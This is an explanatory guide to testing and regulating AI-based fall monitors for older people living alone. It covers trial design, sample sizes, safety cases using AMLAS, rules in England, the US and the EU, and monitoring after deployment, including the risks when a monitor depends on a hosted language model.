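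In *Assessment of an automated telesurveillance system on the incidence of serious falls*, Sawadogo, Nys and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 213 French nursing-home residents to rooms with or without a system that detected falls at night. Doctors could review recordings of a fall and change the resident's care. Over a year, 20% of the monitored group and 33% of the comparison group had a serious fall.

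The difference is less convincing than it looks because 31 people left the monitored group early, compared with 18 in the other group. The percentages count everyone who started, although those who left early had less time in the study in which to fall. If all the recorded serious falls happened to people who completed the year, the percentages among those people are 29% and 40%, a difference that could be due to chance.

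The timing of the falls is also odd. The system worked only from 8pm to 7am, but the gap between the groups was larger in the morning and afternoon (47 falls compared with 90) than at night (58 compared with 76). Better care plans could have prevented daytime falls too. Or, as Sawadogo and colleagues suggest, staff may have watched the unmonitored residents more closely and so recorded more of their falls.

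### Did the French questionnaire save money?

The argument for PRESAGE CARE, a French questionnaire system, is partly financial. Havreng-Théry and colleagues report that emergency hospital stays cost €58,976 for its 60 users and €108,641 for the 60 people in the comparison group. Training, nurses' time and extra doctor visits brought the users' total to €64,300. The apparent saving is about €740 per person per year.

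That figure excludes the price of the system, which was free for the study. A care service that paid more than €740 a year per client for the system would lose money even if the whole saving were real.

The saving may not be real, because the difference in costs could be due to chance or to differences between the groups from the start. The study was retrospective, meaning the researchers looked back at records instead of assigning people to groups in advance. They matched people by age, sex and level of dependency, but not by illness or earlier hospital stays.

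Six people in the comparison group died, as did one PRESAGE user. A weekly questionnaire is unlikely to have prevented five deaths among 60 people in a year, so the comparison group was probably sicker. Users had to give written consent, which very ill people may be less likely to do, while the researchers only had to inform the comparison group.

The article also contains contradictions. In the abstract, the €108,000 is for the PRESAGE users, but in the cost table it is for the comparison group. The text reports 882 days in hospital for the comparison group, while the table reports 313. At least one author works for the maker. The results are a reason to run a randomised trial, which the researchers also recommend, but a commissioner should not include the saving in a budget.

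### Choosing a fair comparison

A trial should compare the monitor with what people would otherwise have. For many older people, that is a pendant alarm and regular phone calls from family. If the new service adds both a sensor and a nurse, a three-group trial can separate their effects by giving one group usual care, one the nurse alone and one the nurse with the sensor.

Randomising individual people usually needs the smallest trial. It works well if staff can treat the groups differently, though couples who live together need the same assignment. If a monitoring centre is changing how all its staff respond, it makes more sense to randomise whole services. People within a service tend to have similar results, so the trial then needs more participants. The number increases by a factor of

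1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people in each service, and ρ (rho) measures how alike their results are. A ρ of 0 means that results within a service are no more alike than results from different services, and a ρ of 1 means that they are identical. With 50 people per service and a ρ of 0.02, the trial needs almost twice as many people.

Recruitment should finish before anyone learns which services will get the monitor. In the Whole Systems Demonstrator, some recruiters already knew, which could have influenced whom they encouraged to join.

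The analysis should then keep everyone in their assigned group, even if they never switch the monitor on. This is called intention-to-treat analysis. In the MOBITEL trial, 12 of the 66 people assigned to monitoring could not work the phone. The reduction in deaths and heart-failure admissions narrowly missed statistical significance when they were included, and just reached significance when they were excluded.

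Excluding people who drop out can greatly change a study's results. In the Berlin study, average health costs were €3,691 for everyone who started with the monitor and €3,766 for their matched comparison group. When Zoellick and colleagues counted only people who completed the year, the monitored group's average fell to €2,599, while the comparison group's barely changed. Some of the people who left had died, and the last months of life are often expensive. A maker that published only the second comparison could claim a 31% saving that came largely from excluding the people who left.

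### Which outcomes to measure

A fall detector is meant to reduce time on the floor, so that should be the main outcome. Researchers can record how many minutes pass between the fall and the arrival of help, and count how many people have a long lie. Hospital admissions matter too, but most have causes that a fall detector cannot affect.

Quality of life could improve even if admissions do not. In the Australian study of push-button alarms, the share of non-buyers who limited their activities for fear of falling rose by 16 percentage points over the year. Among buyers it fell slightly, from 34% to 32%. The buyers had chosen to have an alarm, so only a randomised trial could show whether the alarms caused the difference.

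A test of a monitor should measure carer strain separately. Beynon, Hirani and colleagues (2012), in *The impact on carers of individuals with social care needs*, note that carers worry about leaving the person alone and about emergencies while they are away. A monitor might ease that worry, but its alarms might also wake carers at night.

Researchers should also measure harms, asking both groups about them in the same way. Harms include broken sleep, anxiety, doors forced open, unnecessary trips to hospital and less contact with family. Of the Australian alarm buyers, 13% said the alarm had greatly reduced their contact with family. Two-thirds of those people were happy about it because they felt more independent, so a trial should ask how people feel about the change as well as how often relatives call.

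Reporting benefits and harms together makes the trade-off clear. Suppose a monitor cuts the share of people who have a long lie from 10% to 5% a year and produces 0.02 false alarms per person per day. For every 20 people monitored for a year, one would be spared a long lie and there would be about 146 false alarms.

### Why falls must be counted the same way in both groups

A monitor detects falls that people forget or don't report, so the monitored group can appear to fall more often than the unmonitored group. Suppose each group has 100 falls and people report 60% of them in a diary. In the monitored group, a sensor also detects 80% of falls, whether or not people report them. The study would then count 92 falls in the monitored group and 60 in the unmonitored group. The monitor would appear to have increased falls by 53%, although both groups fell equally often.

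The simplest way to compare the number of falls fairly is to ignore the monitor's own records. Researchers can instead give everyone, with or without a monitor, the same diary and phone them equally often. The interviewer should not know who has a monitor.

Time on the floor is harder to compare, because people often do not know how long they lay there. Sawadogo and colleagues had to drop it from their definition of a serious fall for this reason. Researchers could install the same sensor in every home but delay its alarm in the comparison group until the person has been on the floor for an hour. They could then count long lies in both groups, and the comparison group would still be safer than with no sensor.

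This design raises an ethical problem, because the device would detect someone on the floor and delay the alarm. An ethics committee might accept it if participants understood the delay and kept their usual pendant alarms, and if nobody had yet shown that an immediate alarm helps. If the committee refused, researchers could combine ambulance records with an interview within a day or two of each fall, though the result would be less precise.

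### How many people a trial needs

For a trial that randomises individual people, the number in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the share of people who have a long lie in a year without the monitor, and p₂ is the share with it. The 1.96 sets the risk of mistaking chance for an effect at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference between p₁ and p₂ of this size at 80%.

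If a monitor halves the share of people who have a long lie from 10% to 5%, each group needs 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people. If a fifth are likely to drop out, the trial should recruit about 540 per group. The table shows how quickly the number grows when long lies are rarer or the monitor prevents fewer of them.

| Long lies without the monitor | Long lies with the monitor | People needed per group |
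|---|---|---|
| 18% | 9% | About 220 |
| 10% | 5% | About 430 |
| 10% | 7.5% | About 2,000 |
| 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |

The 18% matches the Cambridge study of people over 90, in which 20 of 110 had a long lie during the year. The 2% is close to the rate among the Australian alarm buyers. A trial that recruits people who fall often and live alone therefore needs far fewer participants.

Halving long lies is also an optimistic target. The detector in the earlier worked example brings help after only 52% of falls, so it could halve long lies only if that help almost always arrived within an hour.

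### What Kuala Lumpur can learn from 50 homes

Kuala Lumpur's planned pilot is far too small to show whether the monitors can save lives. It will run for six months in up to 50 homes in one housing development, Razak Mansion. According to AsiaOne, Malaysia's communications minister wants "to see whether lives can be saved" before expanding the programme.

If 10% of residents would normally have a long lie in a year, 50 homes would have two or three in six months on average (50 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 2.5). A monitor that halved the number would leave one or two. Even a pilot with no long lies would prove little, because there is an 8% chance of that result if the monitor does nothing. Matching the amount of data in the 430-per-group trial would take about 34 pilots of this size, half of them without monitors.

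The pilot can still show whether the service works well enough to justify a larger trial. Fifty homes would provide about 9,100 days of monitoring. At 0.02 false alarms per home per day, that would be about 180 false alarms, enough to estimate the average rate to within roughly 15% if the alarms are not concentrated in a few homes.

A test alarm in each home every month would give 300 measurements of how long help takes to reach the door. The alarms will go to caregivers and security staff, so the tests should also check whether those people can get in. The team can record how often sensors lose their connection or residents unplug them, and what the monitor costs to run in each home. It should note how many people decline to take part and why, because officials expect some residents to be wary of a project that involves two government agencies.

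The organisers of a pilot should decide in advance what result would justify expanding it, because otherwise they could easily call almost any result a success. For example, they might require help to reach the door within ten minutes in 95% of tests, and at least 90% of residents to keep the sensors until the pilot ends.

### What cheaper studies can prove

The table lists other options for a service that cannot run a full randomised trial, ordered from weakest to strongest evidence of a health benefit.

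| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent running** | How many events the monitor detects and how many false alarms it would raise | Nobody responds, so it cannot show any effect on health |
| **Before-and-after study** | Whether health or service use changed after installation | Something else may have caused the change |
| **Matched comparison** | Whether users did better than similar people without the monitor | The groups may differ in ways the records do not show |
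| **Staged roll-out in random order** | Whether the monitor probably caused the difference | Needs many sites and consistent records from the start |

A sensible first step is silent running, which means recording the monitor's alarms without sending them to anyone. This can reveal a poor detector before anyone relies on it. Participants must know that nobody is receiving the monitor's alarms, and they need to keep their usual alarms.

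Before-and-after studies are especially unreliable for people in their eighties, whose health often declines over a year. Participants in Berlin scored lower for physical health after 12 months with the monitor and worried more about falling. Without a comparison group, the monitor could appear to have caused this, although ageing and the pandemic are more likely causes. These studies can also make a monitor look more helpful than it is if people join soon after a hospital stay, as many did in the MANAGE-HF heart-failure study, because they might have improved without it.

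Matching removes some of these problems, but volunteers may still differ from people who don't volunteer. In Berlin, only 228 of the 4,111 people invited replied. Researchers can use insurance records to match people by age and past hospital stays, but the records may not show who lives alone or has family nearby.

A staged roll-out, also called a stepped-wedge trial, suits a council that has already decided to buy monitors but cannot install them everywhere at once. Suppose 12 districts take part and three, chosen at random, start each quarter. Until the last group starts, researchers can compare districts that have the monitors with districts still waiting in the same month. A flu outbreak or heatwave that affects all the districts should then have little effect on the result. Pu and colleagues used the same design in reverse, with wards that stopped using their bed alarms at different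 times. The council must start recording outcomes before the first installation and keep to the random order even if a district asks to go first.

Two reporting guidelines help readers judge studies of AI systems. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers small, early studies of AI systems in real care, so it would suit the Kuala Lumpur pilot. Researchers who follow it describe how people used the system, how often they followed its advice and what errors occurred. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials, including the software version, how the trial handled poor-quality data, and how the system's output contributed to decisions.

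The software version matters because products can change or disappear before a trial is published. The provider of the Berlin system no longer sells it, and the French nursing-home trial ended eight years before its results appeared. If a maker updates its software during a trial, the researchers should give the date of the update and report the results from before and after it separately. A buyer can then check whether the version on sale is the one the researchers tested.

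## Writing the safety case and keeping it up to date

A trial shows what a monitor did for the people who took part, but a care commissioner has to decide whether to use it for other people in other homes, often with newer software. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision so that someone else can check them.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this monitor is safe enough for people over 75 who live alone". This is too broad to test directly, so the writer splits it into narrower claims until a test result, a log or an inspection can settle each one. The case also states the limits of use (which people, homes and software version it covers) so that it doesn't claim more than the evidence supports. For example, a sensitivity measured indoors may not hold in the garden.

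"Safe enough" also needs a definition. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) suggests basing this definition on the performance of an existing system, on published standards or on the views of people who know the setting, including users. For a fall monitor, the existing system is often a pendant and regular phone calls.

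Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in goal structuring notation (GSN). Claims go in rectangles, the reasoning that splits a claim into smaller ones goes in parallelograms, and evidence goes in circles. Rounded boxes hold context, such as the limits of use, and ovals hold assumptions. A small diamond under a claim means that nobody has supported it yet. The diagram makes gaps easier to spot than in 80 pages of text, though it adds no evidence.

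### A worked case for people over 75 living alone

Suppose a council wants to give waterproof fall-detecting wristbands to 200 people over 75 who live alone. If a wearer does not cancel an alarm, it goes to a monitoring centre, which sends a neighbour, a mobile responder or an ambulance. The figures below are invented, and a real council would set its own after asking users and responders.

The top claim is that people who wear the wristband get help sooner after a fall than they do with their current pendants and phone calls, and that the wristband adds no unacceptable new risks. The case covers indoor use, in homes with a tested mobile signal, by people who notice the wristband's vibration. It applies to one software version at one alarm threshold.

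| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **End-to-end sensitivity:** help follows at least half of the falls after which the wearer needs it | Diaries and monthly phone calls reveal 80 such falls in about a year, and the wristband brought help after 52 (65%, with a 95% interval of 54–75%) | The wristband brought help after only 42 of the 80, so the true share could be as low as 41% |
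| **False alarms:** the centre receives no more than 0.6 per wearer per month | Three months of logs from all 200 homes show no more than 360 | The average is within the limit, but ten people get two a week each and stop wearing the wristband |
| **Response time:** someone reaches the wearer within 45 minutes in at least 95% of cases, day and night | In 300 timed test alarms, only six responders arrive late | Five of those six late arrivals came in the 60 night-time tests, a rate of 8% |
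| **Silent failure:** no wristband stops working for more than 24 hours without someone contacting the wearer | Staff disable 100 spare wristbands in different ways, and the centre notices every one within a day | A mobile network fault stops both the alarms and the warnings that they have stopped |
| **User behaviour:** wearers keep their other safeguards | Wearers report as much daily contact after three months as before installation | Families who used to phone every day now phone every other day |

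The council chose "at least half" because its records suggest that pendants bring help after about a third of such falls. It chose 45 minutes to leave a margin before a fall becomes a long lie.

All five claims have to hold. For example, if families phone much less often, that can cancel most of the benefit even if the other four claims are true. A reviewer who is 90% confident in each claim, and treats them as independent, should be only 59% confident that all five are true (0.9⁵). So more evidence on the weakest claim will usually help more than more evidence on the strongest.

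The claims also cover only the dangers the council has thought of. A strap might cause skin sores, a responder might force a door, or a data leak might reveal which homes have a frail person living alone. The council should record these in a hazard log, a running list of what could go wrong and what it has done about each.

Users and carers can help find what is missing from a safety case. In *On the Necessity of Multidisciplinarity in the Development of at-Home Health Monitoring*, Lochhead and Fisher scored 60 papers on how well they addressed ten known barriers to real-world use. Papers with no input from users or carers scored 29% on average, compared with 48% for those that involved users and 37% for those that involved carers. The scores suggest that engineers working alone overlook practical problems, but they do not show that the resulting products were safer when users or carers were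 involved.

### Arguing that the detector is good enough

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a method for building the part of a safety case that covers machine learning. It has six stages, shown here for the wristband.

1. **Scope.** Work out what the whole system needs from the detector. Suppose people are wearing the wristband during 85% of falls, the connection works for 98% of those, and 95% of alarms bring help. To reach 50% overall, the detector must catch at least 0.5 ÷ (0.85 × 0.98 × 0.95), or 63%, of the falls that happen while it is worn and connected.
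2. **Requirements.** Turn that need into something testable, such as "catches 63% of real falls by people over 75, with no more than 0.02 false alarms per person per day".
3. **Data.** Show that the recordings resemble the people and falls the wristband will meet, including slow slides and people with walking frames.
4. **Learning.** Build the model, and record why the team chose it and its settings.
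5. **Verification.** Test the finished model on recordings that played no part in its development.
6. **Deployment.** Install the model on the wristband and test it again, because a power-saving mode might, for example, skip some of the readings it needs.

Each stage produces part of the argument, and after a bad result the team may have to return to an earlier stage. *AMLAS* produces 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a complete published safety case for software that makes a car brake for pedestrians. That is a lot of work for a small maker, though much of it is testing that a careful maker would do anyway.

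AMLAS covers only the machine-learning part. It assumes that the requirements passed down from the wider system are correct, so the wider safety case has to justify them. If people wear the wristband during only 60% of falls, the detector would have to catch 90% of those falls. A detector that meets the 63% requirement would then satisfy its AMLAS argument but still detect too few falls.

### What the law requires in December 2026

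**England** has two standards that call for something close to the worked case. DCB0129 applies to makers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to organisations that use them, including social care providers. A maker must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists the documents that show compliance with DCB0129: a risk management plan, a hazard log and a safety case report.

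The wristband's maker would cover the device, and the council would cover how it installs the device and answers alarms. If a family buys the same wristband in a shop, there may be no organisation to cover installation and alarm response.

NHS England calls both standards mandatory, but according to its supporting notes, health and care bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026. Participants in focus groups held beforehand found gaps in how the standards deal with AI and with monitoring after installation.

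**ISO 14971** is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The maker lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, reduces the risks, and judges whether what remains is acceptable. Safer design comes first, then protective measures such as alarms, then warnings to the user. So a wristband that charges while worn is better than a leaflet telling people not to charge their wristband at night. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk, so two makers could follow it and accept different numbers of missed falls.

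In the United States, the rules that apply to a product depend largely on its purpose. Under *General Wellness* (2026), the FDA does not intend to check low-risk products meant only to support a healthy lifestyle. These products may estimate blood pressure or blood oxygen, as long as they are not for medical use. A product no longer qualifies if its advertising, screens or functions refer to a specific disease, claim medical-grade accuracy, or include alarms that call for specific clinical action.

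Small differences in wording can therefore matter. A wellness product may tell a user that it might help to see a health professional about an out-of-range reading, as long as it does not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. It could not say "Low oxygen, possible pneumonia, call your doctor today."

The FDA states that wellness status does not show a product to be safe or effective. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* notes that the guidance does not specifically address AI, and Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) finds that the guidance introduces new ambiguities. Fall alarms are hard to classify because calling for help does not encourage a healthy lifestyle, but a fall is not a disease either. Makers should ask the FDA about the exact claims they plan to make.

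**The European Union's** Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, covers products that their makers intend for a medical purpose. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Most AI medical devices need one, but some in the lowest-risk class do not.

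These high-risk requirements are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of sensitive uses. That list includes software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending ambulances. The technical standards that would help makers comply are also late. Only one had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

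Systems already on sale when the requirements take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives makers a reason to keep an old model in use even when a newer one is safer. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. The rules may change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

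### How one sensor can fall under different rules

The table shows how the rules would probably treat the same bedside radar if its maker made four different claims.

| What the maker says it does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Shows sleep trends** | Wellness product, if low-risk | Neither a medical device nor high-risk AI |
| **Calls a relative after a fall** | Unclear without asking the FDA | Depends on whether the maker claims a medical purpose |
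| **Warns of a possible chest infection** | Medical device | Medical device, and high-risk AI from August 2028 if it needs an outside assessment |
| **Decides which callers get an ambulance first** | Not a wellness product | High-risk AI from December 2027, even if it is not a medical device |

The maker cannot easily avoid the last category by redesigning the system. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding a person to approve each decision does not by itself change the classification. Splitting the software into linked modules does not change it either, because the guidelines treat modules that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system.

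A buyer should compare the maker's legal claims with the planned use. If a council buys a "sleep tracker" and asks staff to use it to spot signs of infection, the maker may never have tested it for that. An unregulated monitor still needs a safety case, because a fall is just as dangerous whichever rules apply.

### What to log and when to act

A safety case describes a service at one point in time, so its evidence can go out of date. The council should keep logging the figures behind each claim: hours worn by day and by night, lost connections, the outcome of every alarm, the time until help arrived, and falls it learned about in other ways. It should also record the software version and alarm threshold in use at the time, or it will struggle to trace a change in the figures to an update.

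The council should choose limits before it sees the data. Some results should lead to a review, and worse ones should stop new installations or lead to withdrawal.

| Figure | Review | Stop installing, and consider withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| **Falls that brought help** | 9 or fewer of the last 20 | 6 or fewer of the last 20 |
| **False alarms per wearer per month** | More than 0.6 | More than 1.2, or real alarms have to wait |
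| **Responses later than 45 minutes** | More than 5% | More than 10% |
| **Silent failures** | One home unprotected for over 24 hours without contact | The same fault could affect many homes |
| **Wearers with daily contact** | Down 5 percentage points | Still falling after staff have spoken to families |

A single death or serious injury after a missed alarm should also lead to an immediate investigation, whatever the averages show.

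Sensitivity is the slowest figure to reveal a problem, because falls are rare. Suppose the council learns of 20 falls a quarter and treats nine or fewer successes as a warning. If the wristband brings help after 65% of falls, chance alone will trigger that warning in about 5% of quarters. If the true share drops to 45%, the warning has only a 59% chance of being triggered in any one quarter, so the problem could easily go unnoticed for six months. Wear time and monthly test alarms can reveal many failures sooner.

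Withdrawing a monitor can also cause harm, because wearers may rely on it or have given away their pendants. The council should have replacement alarms and extra phone calls ready before it switches any monitors off.

### Testing a new version

A maker that updates its detector should compare the old and new versions on the same falls. Suppose the old version caught 48 of 60 recorded falls and the new one catches 50. The new version may have caught seven falls that the old one missed, but missed five that the old one caught. If all five were slow slides to the floor, the update has made the wristband worse for people whose legs give way.

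A cautious update would go through these steps:

1. Run both versions on recordings of real falls that neither used in training, and examine every fall that only the old version caught.
2. Run both on several weeks of ordinary life to compare false alarms.
3. Let the new version run silently in some homes while the old one continues to raise alarms.
4. Switch a small group of homes to the new version, with a quick way to switch back.
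5. Update the safety case, including its limits of use, before everyone else gets the new version.

The maker also needs to add new falls to its test recordings, because if it tries 20 versions on the same 60 falls, the best version's score will be partly due to luck.

In the US, the manufacturer of an authorised medical device can agree some updates with the FDA in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the planned changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, what limits the results must meet, and how the changes could affect benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

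A pre-agreed plan for the wristband might allow retraining on new recordings if sensitivity does not drop and false alarms stay below the limit. It would not allow the maker to add infection warnings, because that would give the device a new purpose. The plan should require testing on enough real falls to reveal a drop in sensitivity, because weaker tests could let a worse version through.

### When another company controls the model

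If a monitor relies on a hosted language model, the model's provider can replace the model on its own schedule, which makes it hard for the monitor's maker to write a pre-agreed change plan. The maker did not train the model and may know little about its training data, so it can also supply little evidence for the data and learning stages of AMLAS. AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release.

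Successive versions of Gemini caught fewer and fewer staged falls in the thermal-camera study by Junca and Junca. Version 3.8 missed 15 more of the 140 falls than version 3.7 did. A large test can reveal a drop of that size, but a maker with only 20 test falls would expect 16 detections from the older version and 14 from the newer one, and could easily dismiss the difference as chance.

Junca and Junca recommend fixing the model version where possible and repeating the tests whenever it changes. The provider may still retire a fixed version, so the maker's contract should require enough notice to repeat all the tests before that happens. The maker should also keep a second tested detector ready.

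A hosted service can also fail even when its version has not changed. During the study, Gemini 3.8 Flash's response time rose from about 9 seconds to between 50 and 170 seconds, and it often did not answer at all. A safety case therefore needs a rule for late or missing answers. For example, if the model has not replied within 30 seconds, the monitor could ask the person whether they are all right.

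The model also gave a different verdict on 41 of 1,001 laboratory clips when the team sent them to the same version twice, and nearly all of those 41 showed falls. Counting a fall if either answer reported one raised sensitivity on the laboratory clips from 67% to 72%, with no false alarms on 499 ordinary clips. This method doubles the number of requests and needs testing in more homes.

More seriously, the model flagged none of the 22 home clips that began after a staged fall, with the person already on the floor. One of these falls included a simulated long lie of about 20 minutes. The prompt covered only whether someone had collapsed, so if the monitor missed that moment, it could not detect the fall later. Junca and Junca suggest asking separately whether someone is on the floor and for how long. They also advise keeping the clip, the request and the answer for every decision, which would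 let an investigator find out why the monitor missed a fall. Those records may contain private conversations, so the person must agree to storing them and the maker should set a date for deleting them.

### The risk of arguing for a decision already made

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to show that a product is safe tends to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it is not. A maker also has money at stake, and a council that has announced a programme may not want to hear that the programme should stop.

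In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. People could make the same assumption about a fall monitor with thousands of satisfied users, even though most of those users have never had a fall that tested it.

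Supporters of safety cases reply that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to challenge, but this helps only if someone competent has the time, data and authority to do so. A reviewer's signature is not enough, since the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case supported it despite its flaws.

A commissioner can make the review more demanding by choosing and paying the reviewer itself, instead of leaving this to the maker, and by providing the raw logs as well as the summary. It should ask the reviewer to write the strongest case that the monitor is unsafe. For the wristband, the reviewer might look for people who stopped using it, phone families after emergencies that raised no alarm, and test it on slow falls at night with a low battery.

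Everyone should agree before the tests begin on which findings would defeat the safety case. If the maker later argues that some falls should not count, the safety case should give the results with and without those falls.

The commissioner can then ask what the reviewer found and what changed as a result. A useful review will usually lead to narrower use, a design change or another test. If the reviewer found nothing to change in a new monitor for frail people, the commissioner should ask to see how they tried to prove the monitor unsafe.
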